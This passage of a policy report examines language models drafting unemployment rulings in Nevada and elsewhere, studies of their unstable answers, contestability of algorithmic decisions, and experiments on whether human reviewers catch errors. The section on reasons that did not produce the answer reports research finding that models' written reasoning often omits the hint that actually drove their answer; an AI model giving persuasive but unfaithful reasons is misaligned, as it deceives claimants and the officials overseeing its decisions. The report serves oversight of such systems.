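| Successful appeals | 258 of 480 (54%) | 178 of 380 (47%) |
| Wrongful denials that stand | 760 | 3,840 |

Agency B makes four times as many mistakes as agency A but has a lower reversal rate, because so few people appeal its mistakes. Confusing notices could produce this result. The two measures also differed greatly in *Mathews*, where reversals were much more common among appealed decisions than among all denials.

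A high reversal rate is still a useful warning that something is wrong with the denials people appeal. But to estimate the error rate among all denials, an agency has to check a random sample of them.

States that accept the federal delay have an unusually good opportunity to check their planned terminations for errors before anyone is harmed. Until July 2027, they will identify people who seem to fail the work requirement but leave their coverage in place. A state could call 400 of those people at random and ask their employers or doctors for the missing evidence. If 240 turned out to be eligible, the state would know that about 60 percent of its planned terminations were wrong in time to cancel them.

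## Language models that draft decisions and reasons

The algorithm in Arkansas set people's hours of care without giving reasons they could check. A language model, a form of AI trained on large amounts of text to generate new text, can produce a decision and the reasons for it. Nevada's unemployment agency, the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), has been developing one with Google to draft rulings on appeals. People appeal to get an agency's mistakes corrected, so errors in these drafts could weaken that safeguard.

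### From the hearing to a signed ruling

A Nevadan who disagrees with a decision about her unemployment benefits can take it to a referee, who holds a hearing and then writes a ruling. The new process has four steps, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) and Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*:

1. The referee holds the hearing over Zoom, and software transcribes it.
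2. Google's system reads the transcript and the evidence, and searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals for relevant passages.
3. It drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim.
4. The referee checks the draft and signs it if she agrees. If she disagrees, she revises it, and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

Searching a database gives the model real legal text, so it can rely less on what it learned in training, but it can still pick the wrong passage. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both problems.

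The last step gives referees a small incentive to agree, because signing ends the case and disagreeing starts an investigation. But those investigations could also help outsiders begin to judge the drafts, if DETR published how often referees changed the result and in whose favour.

### How much time the tool saves

Carl Stanfield, DETR's chief information officer, told Route Fifty in May 2025 that the AI produces a decision in two minutes and the referee checks it in another three to five. The agency gave a longer estimate in March 2026, when a spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes to the five minutes officials said the tool took. Without AI, the work takes between 10 minutes and several hours. The tool might therefore cut a three-hour job to between 15 and 35 minutes, but it could make the simplest cases slower.

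The cases where a model could save the most time are also the hardest to check. Stanfield said that a hearing can last five hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, that is 45,000 words, which would take three hours to read at 250 words a minute. A referee with 30 minutes to check the draft must rely mostly on her memory and notes. Stanfield answers that she was at the hearing and knows what to look for, which is fair if she reviews the draft soon afterwards.

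Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the agency will save time only if the review is "very cursory". This is slightly too strong, because a referee who has already made up her mind could still save the time it takes to type up the ruling. But Shah's objection gets stronger as more of the saving comes from not rereading evidence.

The backlog that was the original reason for hurrying has also shrunk. DETR had more than 40,000 appeals waiting by 2023, but Sewell told Gizmodo in September 2024, a month after the state approved the contract, that fewer than 5,000 remained. Referees must have cleared nearly all of the backlog without the tool, although Stanfield linked the tool to the backlog being "pretty much caught up". A better argument for the tool is that claims could surge again, as they did in 2020, when they rose from about 20,000 a week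 to 200,000.

### What Nevada has shown so far

DETR's public accounts of the tool are inconsistent. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, reported that the tool had cut turnaround times by up to 75 percent and "significantly improved" consistency. It gave no number of cases and no measure of consistency. It also cited timeliness benchmarks from the Department of Justice, although the Department of Labor oversees unemployment insurance. Six months later, in March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that the agency was still testing the tool and planned to start using it in the coming weeks. DETR had spent about $1.1 million of the project's $2.6 million budget.

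Later that spring, Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, wrote in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, that DETR had rolled the tool out. The column gives no launch date or number of rulings. DETR had already called the tool a success while it was still in testing, so the number of rulings referees have signed with its help would be better evidence of a launch than another announcement.

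To meet the contract, the tool had to reach a decision that state workers judged correct in nine out of ten cases. Sewell wanted the real rate to be somewhat higher. But a 90 percent average can hide a much higher error rate among people with valid appeals. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and 300 of them deserve to win. A tool that wrongly drafts denials for 100 of those 300 and gets every other case right would meet the standard, even though it got a third of the valid appeals wrong.

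A small test would also leave the tool's accuracy uncertain. Gizmodo reported that DETR ran dozens of tests before signing the contract. If the tool had been right in 45 of 50, its true accuracy could plausibly have been from 79 to 96 percent. And if the testers treated the original rulings as correct, they would have marked the tool right when it repeated a referee's mistake.

Amy Perez, who worked on unemployment systems in Colorado and at the Department of Labor, sensibly proposed that agencies use these tools only once they have shown them to be at least as good as a person. To apply this standard, Nevada would need to have a second referee decide the same past cases without the tool. A 90 percent agreement rate for the tool looks good if two referees agree only 85 percent of the time, but poor if they agree 98 percent of the time.

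### Which errors a court could correct

Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that if a referee relies on a fact the model invented, a court may be unable to overturn the decision, because it can't substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's.

The unemployment law published by the Nevada Legislature places a Board of Review between the referee and the court. A claimant has 11 days to appeal the referee's ruling to the Board, which must hear the case if the referee changed the agency's decision but can decline if the referee upheld it. A person who loses at both the agency and the referee therefore has no right to have the facts reviewed again. If the case reaches a court, the Board's factual findings are conclusive as long as evidence supports them and there was no fraud. A Nevada appeals court decision published by FindLaw describes the requirement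 as "substantial evidence".

Under these rules, Carmona's worry is overstated for some errors and about right for others. If the draft cites the wrong statute, a court can correct that as a legal error. If it attributes to the claimant something nobody said, a court should find no evidence for it, provided that somebody notices and checks the transcript. Omissions are more dangerous. Suppose an employer testifies that a worker quit without a reason, and she testifies that she had complained three times about exposed wiring. A draft that leaves out her testimony would still be supported by the employer's, so a court might well uphold the finding. DETR's own tests found a related fault when the tool failed to gather information from every document.

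The tool could also help people challenge rulings. Nevada doesn't require anyone to transcribe a hearing unless there is further review, and the agency may destroy the record after six months if nobody seeks that review. The new process creates a transcript from the start. If DETR sent it with the ruling, the worker could find the missing testimony before her 11 days ran out.

She would also have more reason to look for such an omission if she knew software had written the draft. Nevada doesn't require claimants' consent, and Driscoll wrote that it was unclear whether the agency would inform them. State senator Dina Neal, whose bill to increase oversight of AI failed in 2025, plans to introduce another in the 2027 session.

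### Models that gather facts and find rules

Other states use language models earlier in the process. In Ohio, staff who decide unemployment claims use one to search a 470-page policy manual and the state's legal codes (StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026)). An adjudicator can check the passage the model finds against the manual, but she may not know if it missed a better one.

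New Hampshire has been developing an assistant that uses Google's Gemini model to interview people about how they lost their jobs. Richard Lavers, the deputy commissioner in charge, described it in Route Fifty's *New Hampshire’s benefits program embraces AI amid modernization push* (2025). A claimant starts by describing what happened in her own words instead of choosing from menus. The model then generates follow-up questions based on state law, generates separate questions for the employer, and summarises both accounts for a human adjudicator. An adjudicator who doesn't trust the summary can open the exact questions and answers.

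This is a clear improvement on the fixed answers in Michigan's questionnaire. It also leaves a record of the claimant's own words, which she can point to if the summary distorts them. But if the model omits a question, an adjudicator can't find the answer by reading the whole exchange. For example, a worker who mentions "safety stuff" in passing may not realize that it could make her eligible unless she gets a follow-up question.

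Lavers expected the assistant to go live by the summer of 2025. That June it was still in testing and one of eight planned uses of AI, according to The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America’s Unemployment Safety Net?*. The state planned to stop the model from learning once it went live, so that its behaviour wouldn't drift from agency policy. A year later, Axios still described officials as working with Gemini on claims intake. Utah has a similar Gemini-based assistant, according to Novatio, the company that built it.

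### Colorado's randomised trial

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of such a tool. The researchers worked with the state of Colorado and the federal Department of Labor on a model that helps adjudicators question claimants and employers. One part suggests topics to pursue, such as an accusation that someone fell asleep on a night shift. Another drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit or delete.

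The researchers ran a randomised trial on real past cases. They compared questions written by the model alone, by adjudicators using the model, and by adjudicators working unaided. The state's quality reviewers judged the questions, and the researchers measured how long the work took.

Adjudicators who used the tool worked no better or faster than those who worked without it in the same trial. Their work was still much better than the work in the historical files, and they rated the tool highly, which most agencies would have considered a success. Perhaps people take more care in an experiment than they do with a full caseload. DETR's claim of a 75 percent reduction comes from comparing the present with the past, so it can't rule out this kind of explanation.

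Language models might still help despite this result. Privacy rules required the team to use models that could run inside the state's own secure system, so the team did not test the strongest ones available. The tool may also have made adjudicators more consistent with one another, which would be useful where the outcome of a case depends on which adjudicator gets it.

### Repeated runs and irrelevant facts

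A model that decides cases should give the same answer when it gets the same file twice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this with 500 questions drawn from real disputes between two parties. They put each question repeatedly to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, which were set to behave as predictably as possible. All three models sometimes gave different answers to the same question about who should win.

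A model should also ignore facts that the law treats as irrelevant. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported him. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o, but sympathy for the defendant did not, though it did influence the judges. By this measure, the model was more legalistic than the judges. That may be appropriate when a rule is clear, but not when a decision depends on whether someone had a good reason to quit a job.

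All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current system would err, but the methods are still useful. Nevada could run each of 200 old appeals 20 times, reorder the documents, and swap the claimant's name or correct her grammar. If the result changed in 15 appeals, referees would know which kinds of case to decide without a draft.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

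A faithful explanation states what produced an output. Amsterdam's Smart Check could give one because its score was a sum of visible parts. A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, and those reasons can be persuasive without being faithful.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on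 average than those that included it, so a long, detailed explanation is not more likely to be faithful. Newer models may do better or worse, but an agency can easily repeat the experiment with its own model.

In an unemployment case, the hint might be a caseworker's note that the employer is "usually reliable". The model could side with the employer because of the note, but give as its reasons three good paragraphs about the dates the claimant arrived late, and the claimant would then spend her appeal disputing the dates rather than the note.

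People also give reasons that differ from their real motives, and a court reviewing a ruling signed by a referee checks whether the evidence supports it, not the referee's thinking. If the claimant really was late on those dates and the law makes that decisive, the denial is correct whatever produced the draft. Reasons that don't reflect how the model produced the draft do more harm when the case is close, or when the same hidden influence affects thousands of cases. If a model gave less weight to testimony in broken English, no ruling would mention it, and each would look reasonable by itself.

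To find such an influence, someone has to change the suspected cause and run the case again. Matthew Dahl, a Yale researcher who has studied legal AI, told Gizmodo that it is hard to capture how such a model made a decision in a way that lets people question it later. An agency can at least keep the model version, the instructions, the documents and passages supplied, and the draft before the referee edited it, so that it has what it would need for a rerun.

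### What an explanation lets a challenger prove

Even a faithful explanation may not show that a decision is wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue this in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, using formal definitions for models that make predictions about people.

Let y be 1 if an applicant really is eligible and 0 if she isn't. The *normatively correct* decision, d*, simply equals y. The agency can't observe y directly, so it relies on features x, such as income and household size. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with those features is eligible, and let τ be the agency's threshold. The *epistemically correct* decision is to approve when

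p(x) > τ.

In practice the agency has only a model's estimate of the probability, p̂, and its own record of the features, x̃. Its *actual decision* is to approve when

p̂(x̃) > τ.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from d*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from what the true features and probabilities warrant. A decision can be contestable in one sense but not the other. For example, an eligible person with very unusual circumstances may get a denial that was reasonable given her features but wrong.

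Common explanation methods, Freiesleben and colleagues argue, prove neither kind of error. Suppose an explanation shows that a slightly higher income would have improved an applicant's chance of getting a benefit for poor people. That is absurd, so the model must be wrong about somebody with features close to hers. But its decision about her could still be right. They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead an agency to reverse a decision by its own standards:

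- an incorrect feature value, which would change the decision if corrected;
- overruling evidence, meaning a fact the model did not consider that would change the decision;
- predictive multiplicity, meaning that other models with equally good support disagree about the person.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, examine a popular method called counterfactual explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result, such as "had your income been lower, you would have qualified". It is easy to produce, and most people can understand it. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. By that standard, they find counterfactuals an inefficient way to discover errors in the data or the computation. They suggest letting people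 ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions.

### One denial under both accounts

Suppose a state pays a heating benefit to households whose income will be below $1,800 a month this winter. A model predicts who will qualify, and the state approves anyone with a probability above 0.6. A cleaner earns $1,500 a month, but the state's record shows $2,100 because the wage database still lists a $600-a-month second job she left in the spring. The model gives her a probability of 0.3, and the state denies her claim. With the correct income, the model would have given her 0.9. Her income does stay below the limit, so the denial is both normatively and epistemically incorrect.

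A letter that says "had your income been lower, you would have qualified" might lead her to cut her hours, although she already qualifies. If the letter says "had your income been below $1,750", she can see that her income was already below that and suspect a mistake. But the software that generates counterfactuals looks for a small change that would flip the result, and it might find a different one, such as "had you had one more child". That statement would be true but wouldn't help her discover the phantom job.

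Huang and Grote's remedy works better. She enters $1,500, the model approves her, and she can show that the income figure made the difference. A copy of the record would have been simpler still, because she would have recognised the old job immediately. "We counted $600 a month from a job at this hotel" explains very little about the model, but it gives her the incorrect feature value, which Freiesleben and colleagues would accept as a ground for reversal. Queries are more useful for testing influences that she can't see in a record, such as whether her postcode affects the result.

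Suppose instead that the record was right and she had both jobs, but the hotel has just closed. She has a letter proving it, which is overruling evidence. A model with fixed inputs can't take the letter into account. A language model could read it, which is an advantage of tools like Nevada's, provided that they use every document.

Predictive multiplicity is harder to apply. Suppose her income varies, and six of ten equally accurate models would deny her while four would approve. It seems arbitrary to refuse her heating because the state happened to pick one of the six. But in borderline cases some model will nearly always disagree, so reversing every such denial would in effect lower the threshold. She also can't train nine rival models herself, so the state would have to run the comparison. With a language model, the state could start by running her file through it several times.

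The definitions fit this example well because income is a fact that somebody can eventually check. Many unemployment appeals depend on a judgement that no hidden value of y can settle, such as whether exposed wiring was a good enough reason to quit. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside challenges to the decision-maker's own principles, so a claimant who disputes what the rule means still needs a person with authority to hear her argument.

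### What developers require

The companies that make language models set conditions on how customers use them. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bars automated decisions made "without human supervision" that seriously harm people's rights in areas that include employment and social welfare. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including essential government services. For public-facing services in high-risk areas such as law and insurance, Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review advice or decisions that directly affect people, and requires the customer to disclose that it used AI.

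Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave, comes closer to describing a contestable decision. It ties the legitimacy of power to a fair process, openness, and accountability, including whether people can later contest or undo what was done. Another of its aims is that the model's reasoning be faithful, meaning that it reflects what really drives the model's behaviour. But the passage on legitimacy is mainly about preventing extreme concentrations of power, and the constitution's emphasis on human oversight is mainly about people's ability to correct AI systems. A claimant in Reno couldn't cite either one to get her hearing transcript. Chen and colleagues' results also show that asking a model for faithful reasoning doesn't guarantee it.

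Nevada's process would formally satisfy Google's rule because a referee must sign every ruling, however briefly she reviews it. None of these policies sets a minimum review time or an acceptable error rate, requires an agency to give claimants the record, or specifies who hears their appeals. DETR or the legislature has to settle those matters. An inexpensive first step would be to keep each draft, the passages the model retrieved and the referee's changes for at least the six months that Nevada keeps the hearing record, and to send them to anyone who asks for further review.

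## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

A Nevada referee is supposed to check a draft ruling for the software's mistakes before they reach the claimant. MACPAC's recommendation on denials of Medicaid care also relies on reviewers to catch errors. In experiments and field studies, people given this job have caught some errors, missed many others and added some of their own.

### What review is supposed to do

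Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which roughly means that reviewers can overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

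Green argues that most research gives little reason to expect reviewers to catch an algorithm's errors. People are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. Asking an agency's staff to check the algorithm's predictions is also odd, because the agency adopted it for predicting better than they do.

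He also argues that a promise of human review can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. Objections die down but the flaws remain, and the agency's leaders and vendors can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of an incorrect face match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when people criticised it.

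Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that their reviewers improve its decisions, and then to obtain public approval. This is sensible, but he goes too far in saying that if officials don't trust an algorithm without many human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. Software that misreads one handwritten payslip in ten may still be useful if a clerk can see each mistake at a glance. The test should be whether reviewers can recognise the errors, which researchers can measure.

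### Reviewers who defer

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. They had four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers prepared correct and incorrect suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53 to 100 percent.

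Caseworkers who worked alone got 49 percent of the questions right, and those with suggestions averaged 70 percent. To isolate the effect of wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen one.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% right | 73% right | 18.5% right |
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
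| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

The drop on easy questions is striking because most caseworkers could answer these without help. It is probably somewhat exaggerated, since the researchers classed questions as easy if the unaided group did well on them, and a few lucky answers could have made a question count as easy. But luck is unlikely to explain a drop of 45 points.

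These figures also show how a chatbot can raise average accuracy while causing new mistakes. If it is right with probability q, suggestions improve average accuracy on the 35 questions when

72.9q + 18.5(1 − q) > 38,

which means that q only has to exceed about 0.36. On the easy questions, q would have to exceed about 0.81. An agency with a chatbot that was right 60 percent of the time would therefore see better results overall, while some clients got wrong answers to questions that their caseworkers could have answered correctly alone.

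The caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy had a correlation of only 0.04 with its true accuracy, and they said they followed about 70 percent of its suggestions. They also rejected a lot of good advice, answering only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly even when the chatbot was always right. Their trust had little to do with whether the chatbot was right, which was a bigger problem than trusting it too much.

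These caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide who is eligible. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up, so officials with a case file and a policy manual might do better.

Deference can also lead fair-minded people to make biased choices. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI that favored some racial groups. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose without AI suggestions. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its recommendations about 90 percent of the time. An agency therefore can't assume that unbiased staff will correct a biased system.

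### Reviewers who notice

Better results come from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave the workers a model that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. Reports with the highest predicted risk that a child will be removed from home carry a "mandatory" label, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval before declining to investigate them.

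A technical fault then caused the model to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores and analysed the workers' decisions in 11,802 cases. Planting such errors in a live child protection system would have been unethical, so the fault provided a rare test of real officials.

The workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range. This suggests that the hotline workers had recognised real danger, although the social workers may simply have shared their views.

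The workers did worse when the model overstated the risk. They investigated 66 percent of cases with a mandatory label, and still investigated 57 percent of those that should not have had one. Below the highest scores, they did not clearly discount scores that were too high. The study is therefore better evidence that reviewers notice missed dangers than that they protect people from false alarms, which is the protection someone needs when software wrongly flags them for fraud.

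De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured errors against the model's corrected score, not against what was happening in the family. Some of the wrongly labelled cases may have deserved an investigation because of factors that weren't in the model.

### Reviewers who override for their own reasons

Reviewers can also resist the software without improving its decisions. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone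 who had done well.

About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Professionals working without AI favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The discriminatory model turned the preference for women into one for men.

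The warning evidently did not stop the biased model from influencing people. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair, but the professionals rejected so much of the model's advice that they may well have reduced the effect of its bias. To measure any reduction, the researchers would have had to compare the professionals' choices with those the model would have made alone.

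The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. Those who had said beforehand that they preferred men, for example, were more likely to choose men. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model partly to suit such preferences. But these preferences affected choices just as strongly when people worked without AI, so the fair model did not make the problem worse.

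Other studies have found that people selectively accept advice that supports what they already believe. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders but to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Green cites evidence that judges elsewhere in the United States made more punitive decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. A benefits reviewer who already distrusts some claimants could similarly approve wrongful denials of their claims while questioning denials of other people's.

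### Which conditions matter

The most plausible reason the Allegheny workers did better than the Los Angeles caseworkers is that they had independent information. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, which still contained the correct facts when the model's inputs were wrong. The Los Angeles caseworkers could compare a suggestion only with what they remembered. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the Allegheny workers had learned the job before the county introduced the model, so staff hired later might not do as well. The researchers could not test either explanation, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

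De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that time pressure and complex tasks may also increase reliance on automated advice. Washington's three-second signature checks leave little time to reconsider. But extra time helps only if reviewers have something to check. In Los Angeles, caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds on a question with suggestions and 38 seconds without, so the suggestions neither saved time nor prompted them to check more carefully.

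Reviewers may also do better if they form a view before they see the output. Despite his scepticism, Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm after committing to a preliminary decision. After the hearing, a Nevada referee could easily write down "approve" or "deny" and her main reason before she opens the draft. DETR would then know how often the draft changed her mind. A reviewer who has not held a hearing would have to read the whole file to form a view, which would use up much of the time the software was meant to save.

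Accountability seems to reduce automation bias, but a reviewer may have to answer for only one kind of error. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to ignore a high score but not to investigate a low-scoring case. This, along with the fear of leaving a child in danger, may partly explain why they corrected low scores more readily. If a benefits agency requires a written reason to overturn a denial but only a click to confirm one, a busy reviewer will tend to confirm it. The agency should require the same effort for either decision. Otherwise, the coming federal penalty for keeping ineligible people on Medicaid will make reviewers even more likely to confirm denials.

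Reviewers also can't correct errors in outputs they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on testing AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a person. Clark County's reviewers, for example, did not have to look at the signatures its machine accepted in 2020.

None of these studies gives a catch rate that an agency can assume for its own reviewers, so agencies will have to measure how often their reviewers catch errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

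### A reviewer who catches 30 of 100 wrongful denials

Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 30 of the 100. If she upholds all 900 correct denials, 70 errors remain.

Now suppose she also overturns 5 percent of the correct denials, or 45. There are now 70 wrongful denials and 45 wrongful approvals, a total of 115 errors, whereas the software alone would have made 100. She has made the decisions less accurate overall, but she may still be worth having. By the cost rule for weighing the two errors, she does more good than harm if

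30 × C_R > 45 × C_A,

that is, if a wrongful denial is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful approval. Many people would accept that ratio for food or medical care. The table compares her with three other invented reviewers of the same 1,000 cases.

| Reviewer | Wrongful denials overturned | Correct denials overturned | Override rate | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 3% | 70 |
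| Erratic | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 7.5% | 115 |
| Skilled | 70 of 100 | 5 of 900 | 7.5% | 35 |
| Guessing | 30 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 30% | 340 |

The guessing reviewer catches as many wrongful denials as the cautious one only because she overturns three denials in ten at random. An agency that counted only wrongful denials caught would think the two reviewers were doing equally well.

The totals also don't show which people the reviewer helps. If half of the 100 wrongly denied people write fluent English and half do not, she might catch 25 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. The software's errors fell equally on both groups, but 45 of the 70 errors left after her review would affect people who don't write fluent English.

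### How to tell whether review is real

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it doesn't show how well reviewers catch errors. The erratic and skilled reviewers in the table have the same rate, and the guessing reviewer has the highest. Some of the guidance Green examined nonetheless warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The rate is also easy to game, since a manager can tell staff to overturn 5 percent of cases. It is more useful for detecting when reviewers miss a new problem. If a software fault doubles the number of wrongful denials and the override rate doesn't change, reviewers are probably not noticing. Allegheny County could learn whether its workers noticed its own software fault because it had a record of the scores they saw.

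An agency can measure catch rates directly by slipping pre-judged test cases into reviewers' work, as an insurer could do with denials its doctors review. The agency removes the test cases before any letter goes out. Some must be correct denials, or a reviewer could pass by overturning everything. The agency also needs enough seeded errors to estimate the rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 12 of 40 has a measured rate of 30 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 percent. Pooling 400 seeded errors across an office, at the same catch rate, would narrow the range for the office to about 26 to 35 percent.

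Seeding errors also gives reviewers a reason to stay alert as software improves. If only one proposed denial in 200 is wrong, a reviewer may approve correct ones for days and stop looking for mistakes. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers who had agreed with the chatbot more often before were slightly more likely to agree again. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, and seeded errors provide that test.

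Reviewers may learn to spot the test cases, and managers may choose easy ones. An outside auditor could reduce both risks by choosing real past cases that someone later proved wrong and changing the identifying details. Reviewers can know that some cases are tests, as long as they can't tell which ones. The results will probably still overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because the tests include only errors that somebody managed to find.

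In a blind second review, another official decides a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. If reviewers who see the output agree with it 97 percent of the time, and blind reviewers agree with it in 85 percent of similar cases, the output has apparently changed about 12 percent of decisions. These changes may be improvements, so the agency still has to investigate some of the disagreements.

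Disagreement alone doesn't show that anyone was wrong. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that asylum and immigration judges differ enormously even when courts assign cases at random. The agency needs to know how often two people disagree without the software, as with Nevada's drafting tool. The agency could make disagreement look rarer by choosing simple cases or letting the reviewers confer, so someone else should draw the sample. A blind review, like Nebraska's repeated reviews, can't supply a fact missing from the file.

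Time logs can show that a reviewer didn't read a file, such as when she spent 40 seconds on 30 pages. A long review time is much weaker evidence that she did read it, because she may have left the file open while doing something else. Recording which documents she opened helps a little, though she can open them without reading them. The best check is to compare review times with the errors caught in seeded cases. If reviewers who spend ten minutes on a file catch no more errors than those who spend two, either they aren't using the extra time to review it or the file doesn't contain the information they need.

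Someone who games one of these measures will often do worse on another. Overturning cases at random raises the override rate but also overturns seeded correct denials, and leaving files open doesn't help reviewers find seeded errors. An agency determined to deceive could still manipulate all four, so an outside body should run at least the seeded tests and publish the results.

If managers use the results to punish individual reviewers, reviewers will have more reason to cheat, and the punishment would repeat the blame-shifting that Green describes. If an office misses 70 percent of seeded errors, its leaders should first check whether staff have enough time and the right records. If better conditions don't raise the catch rate, leaders should fix the software or stop using it to propose denials.
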